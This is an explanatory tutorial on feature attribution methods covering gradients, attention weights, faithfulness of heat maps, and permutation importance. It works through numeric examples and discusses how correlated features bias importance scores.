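# Feature attribution for images and text: shuffling inputs, scoring image regions and words, and reading attention weights

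## What an importance score measures

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's predictions by giving each part of the input a number for how much the model relied on it. Software usually displays these numbers as a heat map over a photograph or as shading behind the words of a text. Researchers use such maps to check, for instance, whether a model that diagnoses chest X-rays responds to signs of disease or to a chest tube in the picture. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists 56 papers that introduce a method. These methods do not all measure the same thing, and much of the confusion about attributions comes from mistaking one kind of number for another.

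### A classifier, its features and its loss

A classifier maps an input to a probability for each of several labels. In *RISE* (2018), a paper on scoring the parts of an image, the image classifier ResNet50 gave a photograph of two birds a probability of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". The model scores each label separately, so the probabilities need not sum to 1. In Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), a text classifier gave a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a probability of 0.01 of being positive.

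The features are the parts of the input that receive a score. In the review, they are words or tokens (the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before a model processes it). In the photograph, they could be single pixels, but a standard ResNet50 input has about 50,000 pixels and one pixel rarely matters on its own, so many methods score groups of pixels, called regions. In a table, each column is a feature. The analyst chooses the features before computing anything, and this choice limits what an attribution can reveal. For example, a method that scores words one at a time gives no score to the phrase "not good".

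The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, given the true label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true label. The review above is negative and the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.99, so the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If the reviewer had liked the film, the loss would have been −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The average loss over held-out data, meaning examples not used in training, estimates how badly the model errs on new inputs. Jain and Wallace trained on 25,000 film reviews and held out 4,356.

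An attribution can measure a feature's effect on the model's output or on its loss. Only a score for the loss requires true labels, and it measures how much the feature contributes to the model's accuracy. A score for the output works just as well when the prediction is wrong.

### Global and local scores

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, separate local methods, which explain one prediction, from global methods, which describe the model as a whole by showing which features it relies on across a dataset.

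The two can differ a lot. Suppose "waste" occurs in one review in twenty, and deleting it there moves the probability by 0.40 on average. Averaged over all reviews, the effect is 0.02, so the word may not make it into a list of the model's top features, even though it could have decided the prediction for the review above. Image attributions are mostly local because a pixel position, unlike a column in a table, doesn't mean the same thing in every example. The pixel in row 10, column 10 is sky in one photograph and fur in the next, so an average over photographs has no clear meaning.

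### Where the numbers come from

The most direct way to get a score is to change the input and rerun the model. If deleting "waste" from the review raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.25, the score of "waste" is 0.24. This works with any model, because the analyst needs only inputs and outputs. *RISE* used a more elaborate version to trace the 39% for "person" to parts of the birds. The drawback is computing time. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), a test of medical image models, blanking out one patch at a time took 256 runs for each X-ray. The analyst also has to put something in place of whatever they removed, and this replacement value affects the score.

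Neural networks are differentiable, which allows a shortcut. The gradient of the output S is the list of its partial derivatives ∂S/∂x_i, and each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a linear model, S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, whose gradient is simply (w_1, w_2). If w_1 is 3, raising x_1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields the derivatives for all pixels at once. (A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so for text the derivatives concern the numbers that represent the word inside the network.)

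Some models also compute weights over their input while making a prediction, and an analyst can read these without further computation. Attention weights are the main example. The model uses them to mix vectors. They are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like an attribution, but researchers dispute whether they also measure how much the model relies on each part of the input. Jain and Wallace concluded that they mostly do not. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on how one defines explanation.

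Different methods often rank the features of the same input differently. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey summarise, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Only some of this disagreement is error. Suppose a model has a single feature x and the output 1/(1 + e^(−8x)). At x = 1, the output is 0.9997 and its derivative is about 0.003, so the feature hardly matters according to the gradient. But setting x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of very small changes to the input, while setting x to 0 measures the effect of a large one. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, found the same effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. The gradient maps were nearly blank for the zeros that the model recognised most confidently.

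### Inside an attention layer

Most of the text classifiers in the dispute over attention share one simple design, which *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) gives as a formula.

1. An encoder turns the tokens into vectors h_1, h_2 and so on, one per token. The encoder here is usually a recurrent network that processes the text forwards and backwards, so h_i describes token i together with its surroundings.
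2. A small function gives each vector a score e_i. A common form is e_i = vᵀ tanh(W h_i), where training sets the vector v and the matrix W.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k).
4. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, c = Σ_i a_i h_i. The classifier computes its probability from c alone.

In question answering, the score also depends on a vector for the question. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which a "query" and a set of "keys" produce the weights that are applied to a set of "values". In the film-review classifier, h_i is both key and value.

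Suppose the three tokens "what a waste" have scores of 0, 0 and 2.08. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 8, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. To get a probability, the classifier multiplies c by a trained vector θ and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Since c is a sum, θ·c splits into one term per token, a_i (θ·h_i). If θ·h_i is −6 for "what", 0 for "a" and −5 for "waste", the terms are −0.6, 0 and −4.0. They add up to −4.6, which gives a probability of 0.01 that the review is positive.

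So the attention weight is only one factor in each term. A token with a large weight and a θ·h_i near zero adds almost nothing to the prediction. The weight of 0.8 also doesn't show that "waste" pushed the prediction towards "negative" rather than "positive". The encoder has already mixed the following words into the vector for "what", which explains its odd-looking −6, so a weight on a position is not quite a weight on the word written there.

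A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes many such sets of weights in parallel, one per attention head, and builds a new weighted sum for every token. It repeats this in each layer, so the weights in later layers apply to vectors that have already been mixed repeatedly.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heat map as one that marks all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who receives a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation,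 may be worse off than one who receives no explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues produced a clear case of a convincing map that is wrong about the model. They took a network that recognises objects, a photograph of a bird, and a heat map from a method called Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. The map traced the bird neatly. Then they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing that it had learned was left. The map stayed essentially the same. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, draws a similar picture. The map convinces because the photograph has a bird in it, and the viewer supplies the rest. (The plain gradient did change when the weights did.)

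*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) complicates one of the field's best-known successes, in which a heat map revealed that a classifier of horses and cars relied on a photographer's watermark. The researchers trained classifiers of cats and dogs in three settings: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with a watermark on half of each, and with no watermarks. The watermark could help a model guess the class only in the first setting. When that link was removed, those models' AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks dogs above cats (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 to 0.79. But five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variance in how much importance its area received, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

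This does not quite prove that the maps are unfaithful. The models that had never seen a watermark also did worse on test images that contained them (0.85 against 0.90), so the watermark affected their output somehow. But an engineer could not have used the maps to tell which model had learned the shortcut.

Models can even be trained directly for plausibility. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) penalised clothing classifiers during training when their heat maps highlighted areas outside the garment. The share of importance on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where a built-in shortcut no longer matched the label rose by only 1.6 points at most.

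Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, and they extend this to tests of whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would contain no information about the model's reasoning. They also think that no explanation is perfectly faithful, because any summary of a large network leaves something out. They ask instead for a way to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and set of inputs. This standard seems sensible, though their paper leaves open how to compute it.

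A map can also correctly locate the model's evidence and still explain little. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes a photograph of a dog with two nearly identical heat maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

### The model and the world

Even a perfectly faithful importance score describes only one model. For this reason, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance". Model reliance is how much a given model's accuracy depends on a feature, and they measure it by scrambling the feature's values.

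Raskutti and colleagues give a small example in which a model's reliance on an input differs from that input's importance. A table contains the same measurement twice, as x_1 and x_2, and the outcome equals that measurement. The model f = x_2 predicts perfectly and does not use x_1, so any faithful method must give x_1 a score of zero, even though x_1 also predicts the outcome perfectly. Another model, f = ½x_1 + ½x_2, is just as accurate and relies on both. Real datasets rarely contain exact copies, but they contain many near copies, so Fisher and colleagues recommend looking at the range of reliance across all models that predict about equally well.

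A model may also leave out a useful feature because the model fits the data badly, or because using the feature would not lower its loss. Ewald and colleagues describe an outcome whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. A model that minimises squared error only has to predict the average correctly, so the best possible model by that standard does not use the second feature.

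A model can also rely on a feature that isn't associated with the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a hum, and another records only the hum. The best way to recover the voice is to subtract the second recording from the first, so a good model relies heavily on the second recording, even though it carries no information about the voice on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Clark and colleagues criticize attribution methods for giving suppressors high scores, because they think an important feature must be associated with the outcome. Their criticism is reasonable if the aim is to discover what predicts the outcome, but a suppressor should score high if the aim is to measure what the model relies on.

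Reliance is also different from causation. If rain causes accidents only by making roads wet, a model that has a column for wet roads can predict accidents without using the column for rain. Rain then gets a score of zero, even though stopping the rain would prevent accidents.

Which of these a person needs depends on their goal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction about them, with biologists, who train a model to learn about the biology. The applicants are asking which features the model relied on. For the biologists, a model's reliance on a feature is a clue about the biology, and a better clue if several accurate models rely on the same feature.

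## Measuring importance by shuffling a feature

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's average loss when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across the examples. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, and it is now a standard tool for models that take a table as input. It gives each feature a single score across all the examples, and it takes little compute because it requires no further training.

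### The procedure

1. Run the model on a table of labelled examples and record its average loss.
2. Shuffle the values in one column, and leave the labels and all the other columns as they are.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, without retraining it, and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and average the differences.

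The analyst then restores the column and moves on to the next one. A shuffled column contains the same values as before, but they no longer carry any information about the labels. If the model doesn't use the feature, its predictions stay the same and the importance is exactly zero. (Shuffling also breaks the column's link with the other columns, which causes trouble when features are correlated. The next section deals with that.)

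For n examples and one shuffle, the formula is

importance of feature j = (1/n) Σ_i [L(y_i, f(x̃_i)) − L(y_i, f(x_i))]

where f is the model, L is the loss, y_i is the label of example i, and x̃_i is example i with the shuffled value in column j. Some papers leave out the 1/n, among them Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, so their scores grow with the number of rows.

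Breiman's original version depends on how random forests work. A forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement. The rows missing from a tree's sample, about 37% of the total, are called its "out-of-bag" rows. Breiman shuffled the feature within each tree's out-of-bag rows, computed the rise in that tree's loss, and averaged over the trees. Every score therefore comes from rows that the tree has not trained on, and the analyst doesn't have to set any data aside. However, the result describes the individual trees, while people use the predictions of the whole forest. Fisher and colleagues instead shuffle the inputs of the complete model, so their version works for any kind of model.

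Fisher and colleagues also remove the randomness of the shuffle. They give each row the feature value of every other row in turn, and average the loss over all n(n − 1) pairs:

switched loss = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ_i Σ_{k≠i} L(y_i, f(x_i with feature j taken from row k))

A table of 10,000 rows requires about 100 million predictions per feature, but for linear models there is a shortcut that requires computation only in proportion to the number of rows.

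### A four-row example

This example uses four rows (x_1, x_2, y): (0,0,0), (1,0,2), (0,1,1) and (1,1,3). The model f = 2x_1 + x_2 predicts y exactly in every row. The table replaces each row's x_1 with the x_1 value from each of the other three rows in turn.

| Row (x_1, x_2) | Outcome | x_1 from the other rows | New predictions | Squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 4, 0, 4 |
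| (1,0) | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 4, 4, 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 3 | 0, 4, 4 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 1 | 4, 0, 4 |

The errors add up to 32 over 12 pairs, so the importance of x_1 is 2.67. A wrong value of x_2 moves the prediction by only 1, so the errors add up to 8 over 12 pairs, and the importance of x_2 is 0.67.

The measured importance varies from one random shuffle to the next. The x_1 column has six distinct arrangements. One leaves every value in place and gives an importance of 0, four change two rows and give 2, and one changes all four rows and gives 4. The average is 2.0, which is lower than 2.67 because a random shuffle sometimes leaves a row with its own value. This effect shrinks as the number of rows grows. For x_2 the possible results are 0, 0.5 and 1. An analyst who shuffles each column only once will therefore rank x_2 above x_1 about 14% of the time.

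To reduce computation, Fisher and colleagues suggest replacing the full set of pairs with a single split, cutting the table in half and swapping the feature's values between the halves, row by row. This method is correct on average if the rows are in random order, but here they are not. Rows 1 and 3 have the same x_1, and so do rows 2 and 4, so the half-split gives 0 for x_1 and 1 for x_2.

### Differences and ratios

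Fisher and colleagues mostly report the ratio of the switched loss to the original loss, rather than the difference. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. In the four-row example the original loss is zero, so only the difference is defined.

The ratio also behaves oddly when the original loss is merely small. Suppose the outcomes contained unpredictable noise with variance 0.25. The expected differences would still be 2.67 and 0.67, but the ratios would be 11.7 and 3.7. With a noise variance of 1, the ratios would fall to 3.7 and 1.7, even though the model uses the features in exactly the same way. The ratio does have the advantage of not depending on the units of the outcome, whereas a difference in squared error is 10,000 times larger for prices in cents than for prices in euros. Within one model,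 both measures rank the features identically because every ratio has the same denominator. The difference is the safer default, and printing the original loss next to it lets readers compute the ratio.

### What the score means for a linear model

For a linear model with squared error, a short derivation shows what permutation importance measures. Let b_j be the coefficient of feature j and e = y − f(x) the model's error on an example. Replacing x_j with a value x_j′ from another example changes the error to e − b_j(x_j′ − x_j). Its square is

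e² − 2b_j e(x_j′ − x_j) + b_j²(x_j′ − x_j)²

The first term is the original loss, which the subtraction removes. The average squared difference between two independent draws of a variable is twice its variance, so the last term averages 2b_j² Var(x_j). The middle term averages 2b_j Cov(e, x_j). This is zero if the model's errors are uncorrelated with the feature, which least-squares fitting guarantees on the training data. What remains is

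importance of feature j = 2b_j² Var(x_j)

In the example, x_1 has a coefficient of 2 and a sample variance of 1/3 (dividing by n − 1), so the result is 2 · 2² · 1/3 ≈ 2.67.

Fisher and colleagues give a general formula that keeps the middle term, and that term can make the importance negative. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, the outcome is −x, and a model predicts +x. Its average squared error is 4. Shuffling x lowers the error to 2, because a random guess is better on average than a guess in the wrong direction. Small negative scores are usually noise from the shuffle or the sample, but a large one suggests that the model has the sign of a relationship wrong.

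Hooker and colleagues state that a feature with variance 1 has an importance of b_j², half of the result above. They define importance differently, averaging the model's prediction over all values of the feature before computing the loss. For a linear model, this amounts to replacing the feature with its mean. In the four-row example, setting x_1 to 0.5 shifts each prediction by 1, so the squared error rises by 1.0, half of the average increase of 2.0 over random shuffles. Shuffling raises the error more because it puts in a wrong value as well as removing the right one. Their theorem about actual shuffles keeps the factor of 2. Both definitions rank features the same way for a linear model, but their numbers are not comparable.

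The factor of 2 also appears beyond linear models. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that for squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance is the mean squared change in the prediction when the feature takes a random new value. If the features are independent, this is twice the "total index" from sensitivity analysis, which is the variance left in the output when every other feature stays fixed.

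The linear formula is a useful check on software output. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package and tests it on simulated data where y = 2x_1 + x_3 plus a little noise. With features of variance 1, the formula gives importances of 8 for x_1 and 2 for x_3. For a random forest trained on the data, the measured importances were 6.67 and 1.82. These are plausibly lower because trees predict averages of training outcomes, which flattens the extremes. The forest also relied slightly on x_2 (0.15), which has no effect on y but is correlated with x_1.

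### Choosing the data, the loss and the number of shuffles

A flexible model can use a column of random numbers to fit individual outcomes in its training data. Shuffling that column then raises the loss a lot on the training data but changes it little on held-out data, where the column was useless anyway. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, therefore recommends held-out data for finding the features that help a model generalise. It adds that a feature that scores high only on the training data may cause overfitting, so computing both scores can be informative.

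Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can suffice for measuring importance if the sample is large and the class of possible models is limited enough. For a large neural network, held-out data are still the sensible choice. Whichever data the analyst uses, scikit-learn's documentation advises first checking that the model predicts well on held-out data, because a feature that is unimportant to a poor model may be very important to a good one.

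The loss should match what the analyst cares about. Accuracy changes only when predictions cross the decision threshold. If shuffling a feature lowers the probability of the true label from 0.95 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same, while the logarithmic loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51. Some measures also produce numbers that look like mistakes. When Burk and colleagues switched to R², the share of variance that a model explains, x_1 got an importance of 1.62. R² can't exceed 1, but it is negative when predictions are worse than guessing the mean, so shuffling a feature can lower it by more than 1.

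An analyst can also shuffle several columns together, using the same new order for each, to get one score for the group. This makes sense when the columns encode one thing, such as a set of yes/no columns for a person's country.

The number of shuffles matters most for small tables. In the four-row example, the score of x_1 has a standard deviation of 1.15 from one shuffle to the next. Averaging ten shuffles reduces this to 0.37, and averaging a hundred to 0.12. With thousands of rows, a single shuffle gives a fairly stable score: for one fitted forest, Burk and colleagues got 6.43, 6.39 and 6.61 from three shuffles of x_1. Once the spread is small compared with the gaps between features' scores, more shuffles waste computing time.

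### Three sources of uncertainty

A score can vary with the test sample as well as with the shuffle. If the loss rises by 0.30 on average over 400 test rows, and the rises for individual rows have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√400 = 0.10, which only more test rows can reduce.

The fitted model also varies. Retraining on a new sample, or with a different random seed, produces a somewhat different model that may rely on other features. A larger test set does not measure this variation, because it only makes the importance estimates for one model more precise.

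Whether the third source matters depends on the question. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model, to a learning procedure, and in the process that generated the data. A bank auditing the model it uses for loans needs only the first, and can ignore the variation between models. A biologist who wants to know a feature's importance in the process that generated the data has to split the data into training and test sets many times, fit a new model each time, and look at how the scores vary.

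These repeated scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Treating them as independent makes confidence intervals much too narrow. Burk and colleagues' package includes a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. The variance of an average over m refits usually contains the factor 1/m, which the correction replaces with 1/m + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. With 15 refits that each train on 90% of the data, the factor rises from 0.067 to 0.178, so the interval becomes about 1.6 times as wide. Earlier work that Burk and colleagues cite recommends 10 to 15 refits for permutation importance, or 25 when each refit trains on 90% of the data. The package issues a warning if there are fewer than 10 refits.

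Burk and colleagues warn that the uncorrected intervals are available only for comparison and are not valid for inference. They also warn that the corrected intervals assume normally distributed scores and still contain the true value less often than they should. Researchers have tested the correction mainly for permutation importance, so its use with other scores is experimental. The correction also requires refitting, so it is unavailable for a single fixed model. For a fixed model, a test can compare the losses row by row, as the package does for conditional importance.

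Testing many features creates a multiple comparisons problem. Among 20 useless features, one will on average pass a test at the 5% level. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the share of false discoveries in exploratory work, and the chance of any false positive when confirming a hypothesis. Most of the adjustments in their software change the p-values but not the confidence intervals. Only the Bonferroni option adjusts both.

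A feature can also have a small p-value without being important. In the simulated data, x_2 had a score of 0.001 and a p-value of 0.004 with boosted trees (another method that combines many trees), while x_1 had a score of 1.62. The models seem to use x_2 a little, but y doesn't depend on it.

Another method, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), gives a more extreme example. It refits the model without a feature and records how much the loss rises. Removing x_4, which is pure noise, raised a forest's loss by 0.004, with a p-value of about 10⁻³³. This is probably because the forest software by default considers two random features at each split when there are four columns but only one when there are three, so removing any column makes the forest slightly worse. The test detected a real change in the learning procedure that had nothing to do with the information in x_4.

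### The range over all good models

Refitting shows how much the models from one training procedure vary. Fisher and colleagues recommend a range of reliance, which they call model class reliance, that also covers equally accurate models from other procedures. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. A model in the class counts as good if its loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest importance among these good models, expressed as ratios.

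If the top of the range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and dropping it has little effect on performance. If the bottom is far above 1, every good model relies on it. A wide range means the data don't determine how much a good model must rely on the feature.

The range of importance depends on the model class as well as the data. In the earlier table with the same measurement in two columns, the outcome equals that measurement, so every model of the form f = w·x_1 + (1 − w)·x_2 predicts perfectly. By the linear formula, the importance of x_1 as a difference is 2w² Var(x_1), which is 0 for w = 0 and 18 Var(x_1) for w = 3. The range has no upper limit unless the class limits the size of the coefficients.

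Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they trained models to predict its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and accepted models with a loss up to about 10% above the reference model's. For race and sex together, reliance ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, it ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. The ranges don't overlap, so every accepted model relied more on age, prior offences and charge than on race and sex.

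This is better evidence than the scores from one model, 1.09 and 2.78, which could not rule out a good model with the opposite pattern. But the conclusion applies to COMPAS only if some good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. Also, 3.61 is the highest value that any model in the class can reach, good or bad, so it reflects the limits that the researchers put on the class. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that arrest records can stand in for race, so low reliance on race does not show that the COMPAS score is fair.

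In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, intervals based on model class reliance still contained the true importance when the model class was moderately wrong for the data, while ordinary bootstrap intervals began to fail. However, the intervals based on model class reliance were two to four times as wide, and both kinds failed when the class was badly wrong. Model class reliance is practical to compute for linear models and some kernel methods, but Fisher and colleagues left computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

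### Averaging models before computing importance

To get a single number for how much a feature matters in the data, rather than a range, a person can train several models and combine them. They can either compute the feature's importance for each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and compute importance for the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues for the second method. Averaging the scores makes them more stable, but each score still contains its own model's error. Averaging the predictions reduces that error because the combined model is more accurate.

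However, the choice hardly matters for permutation importance. Suppose y = 2x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and two training runs produce the models f = x and f = 3x. Their average is 2x, which equals y.

| | f = x | f = 3x | Average of the two scores | Score of the averaged model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 1 | 1 | | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| LOCO (loss without x is 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

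With LOCO, averaging the models' scores gives 3, while scoring the averaged model gives the correct value of 4. With permutation importance, both calculations give 8, because it runs the same model twice. When the features are independent, the squared predictions have the same average before and after the shuffle, so they cancel. The rest of the score is linear in the model, so averaging the models gives the same result as averaging their scores. LOCO compares two separately trained models, so their errors don't cancel.

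Experiments by Paillard and colleagues support this. On three simulated problems with 512 examples and 20 features, averaging the models before computing importance clearly improved LOCO scores. It barely improved permutation importance scores, even though the combined models predicted much better than the single ones. Averaging the models first also helped on data from 46,382 UK Biobank participants, where ten models predicted body mass index from proteins in the blood. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for the average single model. Its LOCO scores identified two proteins that biologists already link to insulin and fat mass, whereas the averages of the single models' scores for these proteins were hard to distinguish from zero.

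The paper's advice is sound for LOCO and similar scores, and harmless for permutation importance if the aim is to learn about the data. It does not apply to auditing a model already in use, because the averaged model is not the one being audited.

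## What goes wrong when features are correlated, and the repairs

When features are correlated, shuffling one of them can create impossible rows. Suppose a table lists 50 men and 50 women, and 10 of the women are pregnant. After a shuffle of the pregnancy column, about five of the ten pregnant people are men. Hooker and colleagues use this example, and Borgonovo and colleagues add retired children and people who left school before they were born. The model returns predictions for these rows too, although it saw nothing like them in training, and its errors on them go into the importance score. (Blanking out part of a photograph creates a similar problem.)

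Some tables include a feature calculated exactly from other features in the table. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes data from telescopes that record faint flashes of light in the atmosphere. The features include a flash's brightness, the width and length of its image, and the logarithm of the brightness divided by the width times the length. Because the last feature is calculated from the other three, almost any new value in one of these columns contradicts the rest of its row.

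### Two separate complaints

Hooker and colleagues distinguish two problems. The first is with the quantity itself. Free shuffling (across the whole table) treats each feature as able to change while the others stay fixed. Whether that makes sense depends on the application, and more data won't settle it.

The earlier example with the same measurement in two columns shows why someone might object to the quantity. The models x_1 and (x_1 + x_2)/2 are equally accurate on real rows, but if the measurement has variance 1, their scores differ as follows:

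| Model | Shuffle x_1 | Shuffle x_2 | Redraw one feature given the other | Shuffle both in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x_1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (x_1 + x_2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The difference between the models comes entirely from rows where x_1 and x_2 disagree, and the data contains no such rows. In a more extreme example from Ewald and colleagues, the model x_1 − x_2 predicts 0 for every real row, and the outcome is unrelated to either feature. Shuffling x_1 still raises the squared error from 1 to 3.

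The fourth column of the table shows conditional importance, the rise in loss when the analyst redraws a feature from values that are plausible given the other features. Here the only plausible value of x_1 is its current value, so the score is zero for both models.

The second problem is estimation. An analyst may still want the free-shuffling score for the true relationship between the features and the outcome, but the trained model approximates that relationship only where there are training data. Free shuffling also evaluates the model elsewhere, so the score can be badly biased. Hooker and colleagues consider this problem at least as important as the first. They argue that a large bias requires both correlated features and a flexible model, and that this combination is very common.

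### A simulation with ten features

To measure the bias, Hooker and colleagues simulated data from a known formula:

y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0·x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_10 + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The features are independent except for x_1 and x_2, which are correlated through a Gaussian copula. To generate these two, the simulation draws two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9 and converts each to its percentile.

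By the formula for linear models, the free-shuffling score of x_1 under the true relationship is 2 · 1² · 1/12 = 1/6, or about 0.167. The correlation has no effect on it. For the conditional score, the average variance of x_1 among rows with the same x_2 replaces the overall variance. With this copula and correlation ρ, that average is

1/12 − arcsin(ρ²/2)/(2π)

which is 0.017 for ρ = 0.9. The conditional score is therefore about 0.034, a fifth of the free one. It puts x_1 below x_7, which scores 0.042 with half the coefficient.

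Hooker and colleagues trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows each. With independent features, free shuffling ranked the features correctly for all three. With the correlation of 0.9, it still ranked them correctly for the linear models. For the forests and neural networks, it ranked x_1 and x_2 above x_3, x_4 and x_5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x_9, which has a larger one. In a variant with sample sizes from 100 to 5,000, more data removed the bias when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

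Borgonovo and colleagues reran the simulation with different software, and only the forest's scores were inflated. Their neural network's squared error was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear formula almost perfectly. The forest's error was 0.12. The network probably also follows the formula when it extrapolates, which would explain why free shuffling didn't inflate its scores.

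Forests go wrong because each tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows that end up in the same leaf. Hooker and colleagues illustrate this with 200 rows in which y equals x_1 plus noise, and x_2 is correlated with x_1. Splitting on x_2 works nearly as well as splitting on x_1, so some trees do it. For a row with x_1 = x_2 = 0.9, all the trees predict about 0.9. If a shuffle changes x_2 to 0.1, the trees that split on x_1 still predict 0.9, but those that split on x_2 predict about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees are of the second kind, the forest's prediction falls to 0.7, and x_2 seems to matter although y does not depend on it. Neural networks fail less systematically. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data agreed where there were data but diverged elsewhere.

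### Shuffling within strata

The oldest repair shuffles a feature only among similar rows. In the first example, an analyst would shuffle pregnancy separately among the men and among the women, so no man becomes pregnant. With many continuous features it is less obvious which rows count as similar. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, take the strata from the forest itself:

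1. Select the features whose correlation with the feature of interest is at least 0.2.
2. For one tree, collect all the cutpoints at which it splits the selected features, and extend each cut across the whole table to form a grid.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell of the grid, using the tree's out-of-bag rows.
4. Record the rise in the tree's error, and average over all trees.

They tested this on simulated data with twelve features, four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Free shuffling gave the correlated features scores that were far too high. Shuffling within strata gave x_1 and x_2 (coefficient 5) about the same scores as their uncorrelated counterparts x_5 and x_6 (coefficient −5). Correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored too high, but by much less.

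Strobl and colleagues count the equal scores as a success because they match the coefficients. But under the true formula, a perfect conditional redraw would give x_1 only 13% of x_5's score, because x_1 retains only 13% of its variance given the other three correlated features. The strata were probably too broad to remove most of the correlation, and the forest's splits are biased towards correlated features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that conditioning on many features requires wide strata, since each stratum needs enough rows to shuffle, and that wide strata bring back extrapolation.

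Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, found further defects in the original software. It was slow, and its scores varied too much from one simulated dataset to the next. It selected the conditioning features by p-value, so in large samples it conditioned on features with trivial correlations. For continuous features, it also missed U-shaped relationships. Their new version selects the conditioning features separately for each tree, using a test that detects any kind of dependence. It ran more than ten times as fast on their example. The user must still choose the selection threshold. At one extreme, the method is the same as free shuffling, and stricter conditioning moves the scores towards each feature's unique contribution.

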